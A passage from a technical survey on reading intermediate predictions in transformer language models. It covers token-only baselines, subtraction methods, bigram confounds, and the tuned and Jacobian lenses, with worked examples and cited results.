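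The team attributes the importance of nearby tokens partly to how tokenisers split words. Suppose a tokeniser splits "Barack" into "Bar" and "ack". The first layer has to combine the pieces before it can favour "Obama", so a reading of "Obama" at "ack" would depend on both tokens. "Obama" would still be a collocate of "Barack", but a table of token bigrams would not predict it.

The experiment compares activations, not logit-lens readings, and attention could change the activation without changing the top tokens. Cutting the context to the current token and the start marker also forces every attention head to divide its weight between those two positions. This could by itself alter the activation, even if the missing text contained nothing relevant. Context may therefore affect the reading less than the similarities suggest.

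The effect of distant text varied with the type of token. With only the last ten tokens kept, the match after the first layer was extremely close for most tokens made of letters. It was notably worse for very common words such as "of" and "the", and worse still for punctuation. The team suggests that a comma's meaning is usually clear without the tokens just before it, so the model can start using it sooner for longer-range processing, such as summarising the clause. A reading at a comma may therefore depend on text more than ten tokens back after a single layer, and a baseline computed from the comma alone would miss that influence.

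## Subtracting the current token's own contribution from a reading

To find out how much the context contributed to an early reading, such as "Obama" at "Barack", one can estimate the part of the reading that depends only on the current token, called the token-only baseline, and subtract it. Different methods of estimating this baseline can give quite different results because each treats a different part of the model's computation as the token's own contribution.

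In the formulas below, z_ℓ(b | c, a) is the logit of token b in a reading after layer ℓ, where a is the current token and c is the text before it.

### Subtracting the embedding's share

The exact split of a reading into shares gives the cheapest correction:

z_ℓ(b | c, a) − (M e_a)_b / s_ℓ

As before, M is the unembedding matrix with parts of the normalisation folded in, e_a is the current token's embedding and s_ℓ is the observed normalisation scale. We run the model on the text to record s_ℓ, compute M e_a from the weights, and subtract the token's contribution from the reading. If the model has learned position vectors, we can subtract their contribution in the same way.

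Subtracting a component's share of a logit can give a different result from removing the component itself. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured this difference in a model with GPT-2 Small's architecture, splitting its final logits into the shares contributed by single neurons and attention channels. Removing the 4, 16 or 64 components with the largest shares lowered the predicted token's logit by only 42–50% of the sum of those shares, because the remaining components changed their outputs and offset the rest of the expected drop.

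Embedding subtraction also leaves any bigram content that the layers added, especially the first MLP. Suppose that whenever the current token is "Barack", the embedding adds 1 to the logit of "Obama" and the first MLP adds 5. The correction removes the 1, and the remaining 5 looks like an effect of the context. In a model with tied weights, the correction mostly lowers the logit of "Barack" and may hardly change that of "Obama".

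A partial remedy is to feed the embedding alone to the first MLP, as Chen and colleagues did for their bigram tables, and subtract that output's contribution to the reading too. This still ignores how the first attention block changes the MLP's output. It also misses the current token's effect on later layers. *Bigram Subnetworks* cites Voita and colleagues (2024), who found neurons in all layers that respond to a specific current token by promoting its likely successors.

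The correction also misses what attention heads copy from the current position. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) splits logit contributions by input token, which could show how much of a head's contribution comes from "Barack" and how much comes from earlier words. This works best in the first layer, because in later layers the vector at the position of "Barack" already contains information from other positions.

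### Running the model on the token alone

A second run of the model can supply a baseline that includes the layers' work. One gives the model the current token with no text before it, except perhaps the marker that begins every text, and subtracts that reading:

z_ℓ(b | c, a) − z_ℓ(b | no text, a)

Subtracting a baseline reading of the token alone removes the embedding's share and everything the MLPs compute from the token in isolation. But a softmax over a single position gives it a weight of exactly 1, so every attention head copies the token's own value vector at full strength. In a long text, the same head might give that position a weight of 0.02. The baseline therefore contains large attention outputs that the original reading lacks, and subtracting them creates differences unrelated to the meaning of the text.

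Models also tend to treat the first position differently from the rest. Attention heads often put much of their weight there whatever the token is, a pattern called an attention sink. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which cites Xiao and colleagues (2024) on the sink, uses attention shifting away from it as one sign of where a model retrieves information. If "Barack" is the only token, it has to be both the sink and the word the model is processing.

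Keeping the start marker helps because the marker can then serve as the attention sink, but the token can still attend to only two positions, as in the shortest prompts of the Google DeepMind experiments. If the model uses learned position vectors, the token also gets the vector for position 1 or 2 instead of the one for its original position, say 50. Assigning the original position vector by hand fixes this.

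If the tokeniser splits a word, as with "Bar" and "ack", one should run all the pieces through the model together. Otherwise the subtraction will make "Obama" look as if it came from the context.

### Subtracting the token's mean reading

The token can also stay in ordinary text. One collects n other texts that contain it, takes a reading at the token after the same layer in each, and subtracts the average:

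z_ℓ(b | c, a) − (1/n) Σ_k z_ℓ(b | c_k, a)

This removes whatever the current token contributes on average, through any route, with attention working normally.

In this invented example, the text is "We lay on the beach all July under the hot", and an early layer's reading at "hot" gives "dog" a logit of 6 and "sun" a logit of 4. Over many other texts, the mean logits at "hot" are 6.5 for "dog" and 1.5 for "sun".

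| Next token | This reading | Mean at "hot" | Difference | Standard deviation across texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 6.0 | 6.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| "sun" | 4.0 | 1.5 | +2.5 | 0.8 |

The plain reading ranks "dog" above "sun", and the differences reverse the order. The layer still doesn't predict "sun", because a softmax over the plain reading would make "dog" about 7 times as likely (e² ≈ 7.4). With the usual gap of 5 at "hot", "dog" would be about 148 times as likely, so the text about July has improved the odds of "sun" against "dog" by a factor of about 20. The rise for "sun" is about three standard deviations, while the fall of 0.5 for "dog" is well within the normal variation between texts.

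Embedding subtraction could easily miss this. Suppose the embedding contributed 1 to the reading for "dog" and 0.2 to the reading for "sun". Subtracting those amounts would leave 5 and 3.8, so "dog" would stay ahead, because most of its usual advantage came from the layers.

A rise of three standard deviations is good evidence for a token chosen in advance, but poor evidence for one found by sorting the whole vocabulary. If the differences followed a normal distribution, about 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would rise by more than three standard deviations by chance. The top of a sorted list of differences may therefore be mostly noise, including tokens whose logits rose from very low to low.

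Mean subtraction also removes information about the token's meaning. "Hot" suggests heat in most texts where it appears, so a layer might raise the logits of "weather" and "temperature" by 3 at nearly every "hot". The mean then includes almost all of that increase, and little of it remains after subtraction. Someone who saw only the corrected reading might conclude that the layer has no information about heat. "Barack" is a more extreme case because nearly all texts that contain it are about the same man. Its mean reading includes the model's information about him as well as the bigram statistics, and subtracting the mean removes both.

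The choice of texts matters for a related reason. People write "hot" more often in texts about weather and food than in texts about tax law, so an average over natural occurrences already includes some summer, and subtracting it understates the effect of the beach. Oskin avoids this by substituting every token into the same contexts at the same position. If u_ℓ(c, t) is the input to layer ℓ's MLP when token t stands at that position in context c, the token's entry in the table for that layer is

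Ẽ[ℓ, t] = average of u_ℓ(c, t) over all contexts c

Every token gets the same contexts, so differences between entries come from the tokens. But many of the resulting texts make no sense, and the model may react to that as well as to the token.

Oskin built this table to find which tokens activate a given neuron, not to correct readings. Comparing a neuron's input weights with the table recovered 58.9% of the eight tokens that activate it most strongly. Projecting the weights through the vocabulary, as the logit lens does with activations, recovered 7%, against 1.6% by chance. A token's contribution inside the layers is evidently quite different from its vector in the vocabulary, which is a good reason to subtract a measured mean rather than the embedding.

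*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) applies similar reasoning to single attention heads. It predicts what a head would output without contextual computation and uses the actual output's deviation from that prediction to estimate how much the head did. The deviation rose with in-context learning, a model's use of patterns that appear only in its prompt. This supports the idea that departures from an average track the use of context, although the paper measures head outputs, not scores over the vocabulary.

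### Comparing the reading with a bigram table

The subtractions so far remove anything that depends on the current token, whether or not it has to do with bigrams. A comparison with corpus counts tests for bigrams specifically. Raw counts won't do, because most pairs never occur and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one first mixes in a little of each token's overall frequency:

P̃(b | a) = [count(a, b) + k P(b)] / [count(a) + k]

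Suppose "hot" occurs 10,000 times in a corpus, and "dog" follows it 200 times but "sun" never does. If "dog" and "sun" each make up 0.01% of all tokens and k is 100, the smoothed probabilities are about 0.02 for "dog" and one in a million for "sun".

One can then calculate the rank correlation between the reading and P̃ over the possible next tokens, or fit a regression:

z_ℓ(b | c, a) = α + γ log P̃(b | a) + remainder_b

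The constant α is needed because the logits at any position can be shifted by an arbitrary constant. The slope γ allows for readings that are flatter than real probabilities, as in the first half of Llama-2's layers. The remainder after subtraction is the corrected reading.

The rank correlation can mislead if it covers the whole vocabulary. For pairs that never occur, P̃ is proportional to P(b), so their order depends only on how common b is. If 5,000 tokens follow "hot" in the corpus, the table ranks the other 45,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary only by frequency. A correlation over the whole vocabulary would then mostly measure whether the reading favours common tokens. A better test would include only pairs that occur several times, and repeat the comparison with PMI, which leaves frequency out.

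The bigram counts should come from the model's training text, or similar text, and must use the model's tokeniser. Even with perfect counts, the regression can attribute to the bigram some of the score that comes from the context. For example, in a text about the 2012 election, the bigram and the context both favour "Obama" after "Barack", but the regression attributes the whole score to the bigram.

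### Changing only the context

The remaining method doesn't estimate a baseline at all. One keeps the current token and its position, changes the earlier text from c to c′, and takes the difference:

z_ℓ(b | c, a) − z_ℓ(b | c′, a)

For the beach sentence, c′ might be the start of "He went back to the stall for another hot", with the length adjusted so that "hot" has the same position. Both readings contain whatever the model adds at every "hot", so subtracting one from the other largely removes it. Mean subtraction averages this difference over many alternative texts.

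The cancellation is not quite complete, because the final normalisation may divide by different numbers in the two texts. Suppose the token's own contribution to the "dog" logit is 13 before the division. If the divisor s_ℓ is 2 in one text and 2.6 in the other, the token adds 6.5 to the logit in the first and 5 in the second, a difference of 1.5 even though its contribution before the division is the same. Mean subtraction has the same weakness, so s_ℓ is worth reporting with either method.

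A single difference also can't show which of the two texts is unusual. Replacing one earlier word, such as "July" with "March", is more informative than replacing all of them. The tokens immediately before the current one should normally stay the same, because they may belong to the same word.

If the difference is close to zero, the context may still have reached the activation. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, passed the output of each attention block through the final normalisation and unembedding in models with GPT-2 Small's architecture. In every layer, the result was 75–96 degrees from the model's final logits, so attention hardly ever pushed directly towards the answer. Oskin argues that this protects the prediction. Turning the heads' value vectors 10 degrees towards the unembedding's directions did 64 times as much damage as a random turn of the same size.

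On this account, attention could bring "July" to the position of "hot" in the first layer without raising "sun" in the reading. But the angle shows only that attention doesn't favour the final answer, and its output could still raise or lower other tokens. Comparing the activations themselves, as the Google DeepMind team did, can detect context that the unembedding doesn't pick up.

### The direct path is part of the prediction

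A reasonable objection to all of these subtractions is that they remove part of the model's prediction. Elhage and colleagues derived the direct path as a term in the model's output, so its scores are as much a part of the prediction as anything the layers add. The same is true of bigram scores from the first MLP. If the model is about to output "Obama" after "Barack" because the two words usually go together, a corrected reading that puts "Obama" near zero misrepresents the prediction.

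The objection is correct about any claim that a model predicts a certain token at a certain layer. Only the plain reading can support such a claim, subject to the general limits of the logit lens. A corrected reading shows how this text has changed the scores compared with other texts. In the invented example, "dog" is the right answer to what the model predicts, and "sun" is the right answer to what the text has changed.

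How much the final prediction depends on the embedding also varies. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin switched off every neuron and attention channel at the position of the prediction, leaving only the embedding, and the model still produced the same token in 12% of 150 cases. That share is high for a model with tied weights, whose embedding should usually favour the current token, but the sample included only predictions to which the model had given a probability of at least 0.3. Oskin excluded the 12% from the search for the components behind a prediction, because the embedding alone was enough to produce the token. In the copy-suppression experiment on GPT-2 Small, by contrast, removing the embedding after the first layer left the average loss practically unchanged.

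### Subtracting what the model has already removed

Embedding subtraction assumes that the embedding is still in the residual stream. If later layers have written its negative, only a fraction f of it remains, and subtracting the whole embedding leaves (f − 1) e_a, a negative multiple of the current token's embedding. With tied weights, this term moves "hot" and tokens with similar vectors, perhaps "Hot" and "warm", towards the bottom of the corrected reading and raises tokens whose vectors point the other way. A reader could easily mistake the raised tokens for an effect of the context.

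Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, gives figures for GPT-2 Medium that suggest how large this image could be. The study splits each MLP's input into the embedding and everything else. The embedding has a length of about 3.1, and the rest grows from 6.3 at layer 1 to 9.7 at layer 23. The cosine between the two parts is about −0.35. If that cosine holds at both layers, the part of the rest that lies along the embedding is

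layer 1: −0.35 × 6.3 / 3.1 ≈ −0.71 embeddings

layer 23: −0.35 × 9.7 / 3.1 ≈ −1.10 embeddings

About 29% of the embedding would then remain at layer 1 and none at layer 23. Subtracting the full embedding would leave a negative copy of it, at 71% of its original size at layer 1 and 110% at layer 23.

Balogh suggests that the context actively overwrites the token's identity, but the negative cosine is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The paper describes collecting MLP inputs after layer normalisation. If it subtracted unnormalised embeddings from those inputs, the subtraction alone could have produced the negative cosine. For example, if subtracting a vector of length 3.1 from an unrelated one leaves a result of length 6.3, the cosine between the result and the subtracted vector is −3.1/6.3, or about −0.49. The remainder is also only loosely "context", because it includes whatever earlier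 MLPs computed from the current token alone.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though. In Oskin's model for *Through the Looking Glass*, the stream's alignment with the current token began at 0.45 and disappeared within one layer. The bottom two layers seem to move the token's information into directions that the unembedding doesn't read. A vector that Oskin added before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction at the output, compared with up to eight tenths for one added in the last third of the model. In such a model, subtracting the embedding after the first layer would mostly subtract a component that the stream no longer contains.

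Elhage and colleagues had already suggested in 2021 that some components free up space in the stream by reading a vector and writing its negative. They had seen MLP neurons whose output weights nearly opposed their input weights, and attention heads that looked at the current token and seemed to reverse what they read. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, tested this idea on one head in the first layer of a four-layer model. They measured how much of a vector v a stream h contains with the projection ratio:

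PR(h, v) = (h · v) / |v|²

A ratio of 1 means that the whole vector is present. The ratio for the first head's output stayed near 1 through the second layer and fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention block. Six of the eight heads in that block together typically removed about 91% of the output. When the researchers hid the first head's output from those six heads, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the heads were removing the output in response to their input.

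Janiak and colleagues then showed how this misleads direct logit attribution, which multiplies one component's output by the unembedding to find its contribution to a prediction. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and the first-layer head appears to favour "bottom" over "top". But the head's apparent contribution was the same when the researchers fed it unrelated text, so it did not depend on the prompt. Later heads cancelled most of it.

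An early logit-lens reading has the same problem because it comes before the cancellation. A reading after the first layer of this model would include the head's push towards "bottom" at full strength. Larger models may behave similarly. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that in some open models, neighbouring layers tend to write opposing vectors throughout the first two-thirds of the network. A reading between two such layers can show content that the next layer largely removes.

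The head in the four-layer model pushed towards "bottom" whatever the text, so comparing contexts or subtracting a mean reading would remove its effect. Those methods also avoid the negative image, since erasure that happens in every text is already part of the mean. For embedding subtraction, one can measure the projection ratio first and remove only what is there:

h_ℓ − PR(h_ℓ, e_a) e_a

This leaves no component along the embedding, positive or negative. It also removes any contextual information that the layers wrote in that direction, but keeps token information that they moved to other directions.

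### Results that survived a token baseline

Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, come closest to testing early layers with the current token held fixed. They ran six models from the Gemma, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama-3 families on 1,024 web texts of 256 tokens each. At the last position of each text, they compared the activation after each layer with the final activations of the same text and of the other texts. In all six models, from the first layer onwards, the activation was closer to its own text's final activation than to the average alternative, although many individual alternatives were closer still.

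Mudarisov and colleagues tested whether the last token alone produced this preference by comparing each text only with others that ended in the same token. The preference was still present from the first layer, but it was weaker and more alternatives were closer. Because this comparison keeps both the token and its position fixed, the remaining preference must come from earlier text. Removing the activation's component along the current token's embedding also left the preference in place in all six models.

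This is good evidence that context changes the stream within one layer, but much weaker evidence about early predictions. Anything the first layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so early and final activations of the same text will automatically share some content. The study also didn't convert activations into vocabulary scores, so the results don't rule out that "Obama" ranks first at every "Barack" in an early reading while context changes the activation in other ways.

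*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested how much a single activation in GPT-J-6B reveals about the token after the next one. Its baseline was a bigram table counted from 900,000 documents in the Pile, which was right 20.1% of the time. The paper's best method inserted the activation into a run on a trained prompt and let the remaining layers process it. This method's accuracy peaked in the middle layers, at more than twice the table's. The test used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, so the cases were probably easier than average. The paper has no bigram baseline for the next token itself, which is what a logit-lens reading scores.

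One of its examples seems to show a collocate giving way to context. At "Mc" in the text "Marty McFly from", the method's top guess was "Afee" in the first three layers. "Lean" and "Bride" then led at most layers up to layer 18, and "Fly" led from layer 19 of 28. The early guesses all complete common surnames and don't reflect "Marty". But the method uses a trained prompt and all the later layers to turn the activation into guesses, so the plain logit lens might give different ones.

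Balogh compared how well the embedding and the rest of the activation predict where GPT-2 Medium could replace an MLP with a linear map. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the embedding scored 0.567 at the last layer, the rest scored 0.605, and both together scored 0.609. Balogh concludes that whether the replacement works depends on context and not on the token. However, a classifier could probably recover the token from the rest of the activation, partly from a negated copy of its embedding. A second test is more convincing because it compares the same tokens across different texts. Tokens that most needed the full MLP in one set of Wikipedia articles showed almost no such tendency in another, with a correlation of 0.041.

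### A reporting protocol

1. Name the model, and state whether its weights are tied, which normalisation the reading uses and whether it comes before or after the layer's MLP.
2. Choose the next tokens of interest before looking at any corrected reading.
3. Print the plain reading beside the corrected one, with the current token's rank in both, and describe only the plain one as a provisional prediction.
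4. Use the mean reading over at least 100 other texts as the main baseline, and give the standard deviation for each token of interest. With 100 independent texts, the error in the mean is about a tenth of that deviation.
5. Repeat the reading in contexts that favour different continuations, keeping the current token, its position and the tokens just before it the same. Report s_ℓ each time.
6. Give the correlation with a smoothed bigram table over pairs that occur in the corpus, and name the corpus.
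7. Before subtracting an embedding, report its projection ratio at that layer.
8. Credit the context only with changes that appear under both mean subtraction and a change of context.

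## Trained lenses: whether they remove bigram content or add it

The corrections in the previous section subtract something from the plain logit lens's readings. Other researchers have changed the lens itself by inserting a trained matrix between the intermediate activation and the unembedding. Such a matrix should help if early readings look odd because early activations and the unembedding use different coordinates. But it can also map a token's embedding to the tokens that usually follow it, in which case the bigram statistics in the reading come from the lens.

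### The tuned lens

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, give each layer its own affine map, made up of a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ:

tuned_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

The model's own weights stay frozen. Training adjusts only A_ℓ and b_ℓ, to minimise the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's final prediction p to the reading q_ℓ:

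loss_ℓ = average of KL(p ‖ q_ℓ) over positions in a text sample

Each map starts as the identity, so before training the tuned lens is the same as the plain logit lens. Training lasts 250 steps, with a small penalty on large weights.

The map's two parts, b_ℓ and A_ℓ, correct different faults. The plain lens leaves out everything the later layers would add, even if they add nearly the same vector at every position, and b_ℓ can supply that average. A_ℓ corrects for changes in coordinates between layers. Belrose and colleagues found that in Pythia 12B, the covariances of the activations at two layers differ more the further apart the layers are.

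"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also shows that the plain lens fails on several models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT 125M its top token was often the input token in more than half the layers, as one would expect where the embedding and unembedding share a matrix. To measure bias, the paper compares the lens's probabilities, averaged over all positions, with the average of the final predictions. The divergence was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, compared with only 0.0068 bits between the final predictions of Pythia 160M and those of Pythia 12B. The tuned lens had much less bias and came closer to the final predictions at every depth.

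### What a lens can learn from the token alone

Suppose one trains a tuned lens on the stream before the first layer. Its input is the current token's embedding, plus a position vector in some models, so it has to give the same reading q(b | a) in every text that has token a at that position. Let p(b | c, a) be the model's final prediction after context c, and let p̄(b | a) be the average of those predictions over contexts. The loss for token a then splits in two:

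average over c of KL(p(· | c, a) ‖ q(· | a)) = average over c of KL(p(· | c, a) ‖ p̄(· | a)) + KL(p̄(· | a) ‖ q(· | a))

The lens does not affect the first term on the right, which measures how much the predictions vary with context. The second term is zero when q equals p̄, so the best possible reading is the model's average prediction given the current token. If the model's probabilities are accurate, that average is the bigram probability P(b | a).

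The lens cannot reach this optimum exactly because its table of scores has rank at most d, like that of a zero-layer model, so the result is a low-rank bigram model.

A trained lens can add bigram information that the embeddings lack. Suppose a text repeats "one two three" forever, and a model with tied weights has three embeddings of equal length at 120 degrees to one another. The plain lens ranks each token first at its own position and scores the other two equally. If A rotates every vector by 120 degrees in the right direction, the trained lens ranks "two" first at "one", "three" at "two" and "one" at "three". The embeddings contain nothing about word order, since they would serve equally well for the reversed text. All the bigram information is in A, which gets it from training on the final predictions.

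Tied weights make the direct path's scores symmetric, but A does not have to be. So a tuned lens can give a tied model's embeddings a bigram reading that the model's own direct path cannot produce.

In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen tested how well a linear map can reproduce bigram predictions in real models. They fitted one from the input embeddings to the final activations of their bigram subnetworks, then used it to repeat their comparison with corpus bigram surprisals.

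| Model | Embeddings read directly | Embeddings after the fitted map |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.305 | 0.615 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.628 | 0.936 |
| GPT-2 Small (retrained) | 0.680 | 0.921 |

This is why they warn that a trained lens can produce false intermediate predictions. The experiment is not quite a test of the tuned lens, because they fitted the map to a target that was already close to bigram probabilities. A tuned lens is fitted to the full model's predictions, although at the embedding this is nearly the same target on average, as derived above.

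Belrose and colleagues trained the lens on the model's own predictions rather than on the real next tokens, so that training would not reward the lens for learning anything the model had not learned. The lens can still learn information that the model has but layer ℓ lacks. For example, if the first MLP looks up "Obama" from "Barack", a lens on the embedding can learn that association from the model's output.

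A layer could also pass their causal tests without containing a prediction. They found that the directions with the most influence on the tuned lens also tend to have a disproportionate influence on the model's output. But removing the direction that identifies "Barack" would change both, because the lens and the later layers each use it to arrive at "Obama".

After the first layer, the activation also contains some context, which a tuned lens can use to lower its loss. But the loss may also fall between the embedding and the first layer because the first MLP has put the token's identity into a form that a linear map converts to bigram predictions more easily. The improvement may therefore come entirely from better bigram predictions.

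### Frequent tokens as early guesses

The tuned lens gives a very different picture of early layers from the plain one. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta and colleagues applied the tuned lenses released by Belrose's group to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens after the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens in Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the final predictions. With the plain lens, most early top tokens come from outside the thousand most frequent.

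They interpret the tuned readings as statistical guesses that the model makes before it has gathered enough context. They ran two checks on whether training the lens had produced the pattern. In the first, the probability that the lens gave to frequent tokens at each layer was comparable to their probability in the final predictions. In the second, they trained their own lenses with fewer updates for frequent tokens, and the most frequent token still dominated the early readings when its updates were cut by a factor of 1,000.

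The first check rules out a lens that inflates common tokens, but not the averaging derived above. Suppose a token appears in five equally common contexts. In two of them, the final prediction gives "the" a probability of 100%, and in each of the other three it gives 100% to a different noun. The average prediction gives "the" 40% and each noun 20%. A reading that depends only on the token therefore ranks "the" first in all five contexts, although the final prediction does so in only two. The check would not detect this, because the average probability of "the" is 40% in both the readings and the final predictions.

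The second check is harder to assess. The lens trains on whole probability distributions, and "the" has some probability at many positions where another token is the most likely. If the reduced updates affected only positions where "the" was the answer, the lens could still learn its frequency from the rest. Either way, the results suggest that the early activation contains little information a linear map could use to do better than predicting common tokens. They don't by themselves show that the model is guessing "the".

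Common top tokens could reflect either token frequency or bigram statistics, but if a reading depended on frequency alone, its top token would be the same at every position. In Pythia-6.9B, nearly a quarter of the first-layer top tokens were outside the ten most frequent, so the current token or its context must have had some effect.

Rarer tokens would give better evidence of collocates, but the tuned lens does poorly on them. When its top token after the first layer of Pythia-6.9B was outside the thousand most frequent, the model's final prediction was almost always a different token. A strong collocate, such as "Obama" after "Barack", should usually still be the top prediction at the last layer. However, the experiment cut each Wikipedia passage at a word boundary, which excludes pairs of tokens within a single word, such as "Bach" and "elor", where bigram statistics are most reliable.

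Answers with several tokens show a similar weakness. In Pythia-6.9B, the first token of three-token factual answers, such as "New York City", emerged at around layer 27 on average, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. Later tokens are easier because the preceding ones suggest them, which fits a bigram account, but a lens with a good bigram table should find "City" after "York" well before layer 12.

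Gupta and colleagues also found that determiners such as "the" first reach the top rank at around layer 5 on average, compared with nearly layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. If the early readings favour "the" almost everywhere, they will be right whenever the answer is "the", so this result isn't independent evidence that the model computes determiners sooner.

### When the map stays close to the identity

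The derivation describes the best tuned lens, but a trained one may fall short of it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared three lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity, and removing the vector b_ℓ reduced the divergence between the tuned and plain readings to nearly zero.

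They conclude that the tuned lens ignores its input at these depths. That is true of the correction, but not of the whole reading, which still contains h_ℓ:

tuned_ℓ ≈ softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Apart from the normalisation, b_ℓ works like the offset in layer normalisation. It can add token frequency to the reading, but not pairs such as "Barack Obama". The tuned lens therefore seems to add the frequency term and almost no bigram associations in Sonnet 4.5.

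The training method could explain the difference from the fitted maps in *Bigram Subnetworks*. Turning embeddings into bigram predictions takes a large rotation, whereas b_ℓ can learn token frequency without one. *LatentLens* (2026), a study of how language models represent images, used the training recipe of Belrose and colleagues and notes that the recipe's weight penalty pulls each map towards the identity. A lens trained this way might learn token frequency quickly but few bigrams before training stops. This is an inference, and training the same lens with and without the penalty would test it.

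*LatentLens* trained tuned lenses on about 1.15 million image positions and measured how many readings were interpretable. An image patch has no current word whose usual successors a lens could learn. The tuned lens gained 1.8 percentage points over the plain lens on one of four models and did worse on the other three. This is what one would expect if much of the tuned lens's advantage on text came from token statistics. The comparison is loose, however, because tuned lenses are trained to match the model's final output, not to produce interpretable readings.

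### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues propose a lens that never trains on the model's predictions. Its matrix is an average derivative:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t) over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

lens_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

For a single prompt, the derivative measures how a very small change in the stream at position t after layer ℓ changes the final vector at position t′. It covers every route between the two, including attention heads that carry information to later positions. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens. For Sonnet 4.5 they usually stopped at the second-to-last layer, because the last one added noise. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the formula becomes the plain logit lens.

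*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects several outside reviews that Anthropic invited. In his review, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes the tuned lens as regression and argues that derivatives suit this purpose better. Regression finds whatever the final layer tends to contain when a concept is present at the layer being read, including related concepts that later layers compute from it. A derivative measures the effect of slightly increasing the concept, a change too small to trigger the later nonlinear steps.

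The same argument applies to bigrams. In an invented example, let x be 1 at "Barack" and 0 at every other token, and suppose a neuron in a later layer adds max(0, 10x − 5) to the logit of "Obama". It adds 5 at "Barack" and nothing elsewhere. A regression line through these two points has a slope of 5, so a regression lens on the earlier layer gives 5 at "Barack", before the lookup has happened. The derivative is 10 at "Barack" and 0 elsewhere. If "Barack" makes up 0.01% of the text, the average derivative is 0.001, so a Jacobian lens gives almost nothing at "Barack".

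The Jacobian lens should therefore leave out most token-specific lookups after the layer it reads. It would still show a bigram association already in the stream in a form that later layers pass on. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a variant that sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the derivative separately within each and combines the results. If all the "Barack" positions fell in a single cluster containing an eighth of the text, the average derivative there would be 0.008, still tiny. A lookup that applied to a whole class of tokens, such as first names, could come through much more strongly.

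### Early layers and later positions

In a middle band of Sonnet 4.5, from about 38% to 92% of its depth, Gurnee and colleagues describe the contents of their lens as "neither pure echoes of the input nor predictions of the next token". On a prompt that required silent arithmetic, for example, the lens showed the intermediate value "nine" while the model was copying an unrelated sentence. In the last few layers the lens does predict the next token, and in roughly the first third its readings are noisy and mostly uninterpretable.

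In most of these early layers, the lens's top tokens almost never matched the model's prediction, and its scores were hardly more peaked than random ones. The vectors it assigns to vocabulary tokens also fell within a small subspace. One possible reason, illustrated by the neuron example, is that averaging removes most effects specific to one token and leaves only those common to many contexts. Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know whether the early layers contain nothing for the lens to find or the lens fails to read what is there. A noisy Jacobian reading from an early layer is therefore not evidence that the layer lacks bigram statistics.

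The average also includes later positions. The final vector at position t predicts the next token, while the vectors at later positions predict tokens further on. In a prompt of 128 tokens, only 128 of the 8,256 pairs of t and t′ have t′ = t, or about 1.6%. These pairs probably influence the average much more than their number suggests, because the residual stream carries a change at t directly to the final vector there, but the other pairs may still matter. At "Barack", the lens might favour "president" or "Michelle" alongside "Obama", much as word2vec learns associations from a window of nearby words. It would then replace some next-word collocates with associations from a wider window.

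Neither Gurnee and colleagues nor Nanda tests this inference. Gurnee's group tried one version of the lens restricted to t′ = t and another restricted to later positions, and both recovered intermediate concepts about as well as the standard version. Nanda interprets the same results as showing that most of the advantage over the plain lens comes from including future tokens. Neither analysis uses corpus counts. Correlating the readings with PMI computed for words 1, 2, 5 and 20 positions apart would answer the question more directly.

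One result is weak evidence against broad associations in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues measured how often the top-ranked token stays the same from one position to the next. In early layers the rate was close to chance, but it should be higher if the general topic dominated the readings. The result doesn't rule out associations specific to each token, since those could change from word to word.

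### Replications on smaller models

The independent project *JLence* measured how often each lens's top token matched the model's own prediction. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the plain lens matched at least as often as the Jacobian lens. At layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, the Jacobian lens matched 10.7% of the time and the plain lens 2.7%. In layers 19 to 26 of Gemma-2-9B, the Jacobian lens matched 11–14% of the time and the plain lens about 6–8%.

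In the early layers of the Qwen models, the top tokens from both lenses almost never matched the model's output. A good bigram table would match it much more often, so these top tokens are mostly not the ones most likely to follow the current token.

In a small replication on GPT-2, the plain lens generally did better than the Jacobian lens. The test used 60 prompts and measured where each lens ranked the model's final top token. On GPT-2 Small, the plain lens had the better median rank at all 11 layers tested. Its median was between 1 and 43, while the Jacobian lens's was in the thousands in early layers. On GPT-2 Medium, the Jacobian lens had the better median rank at one of 23 layers, by a single rank.

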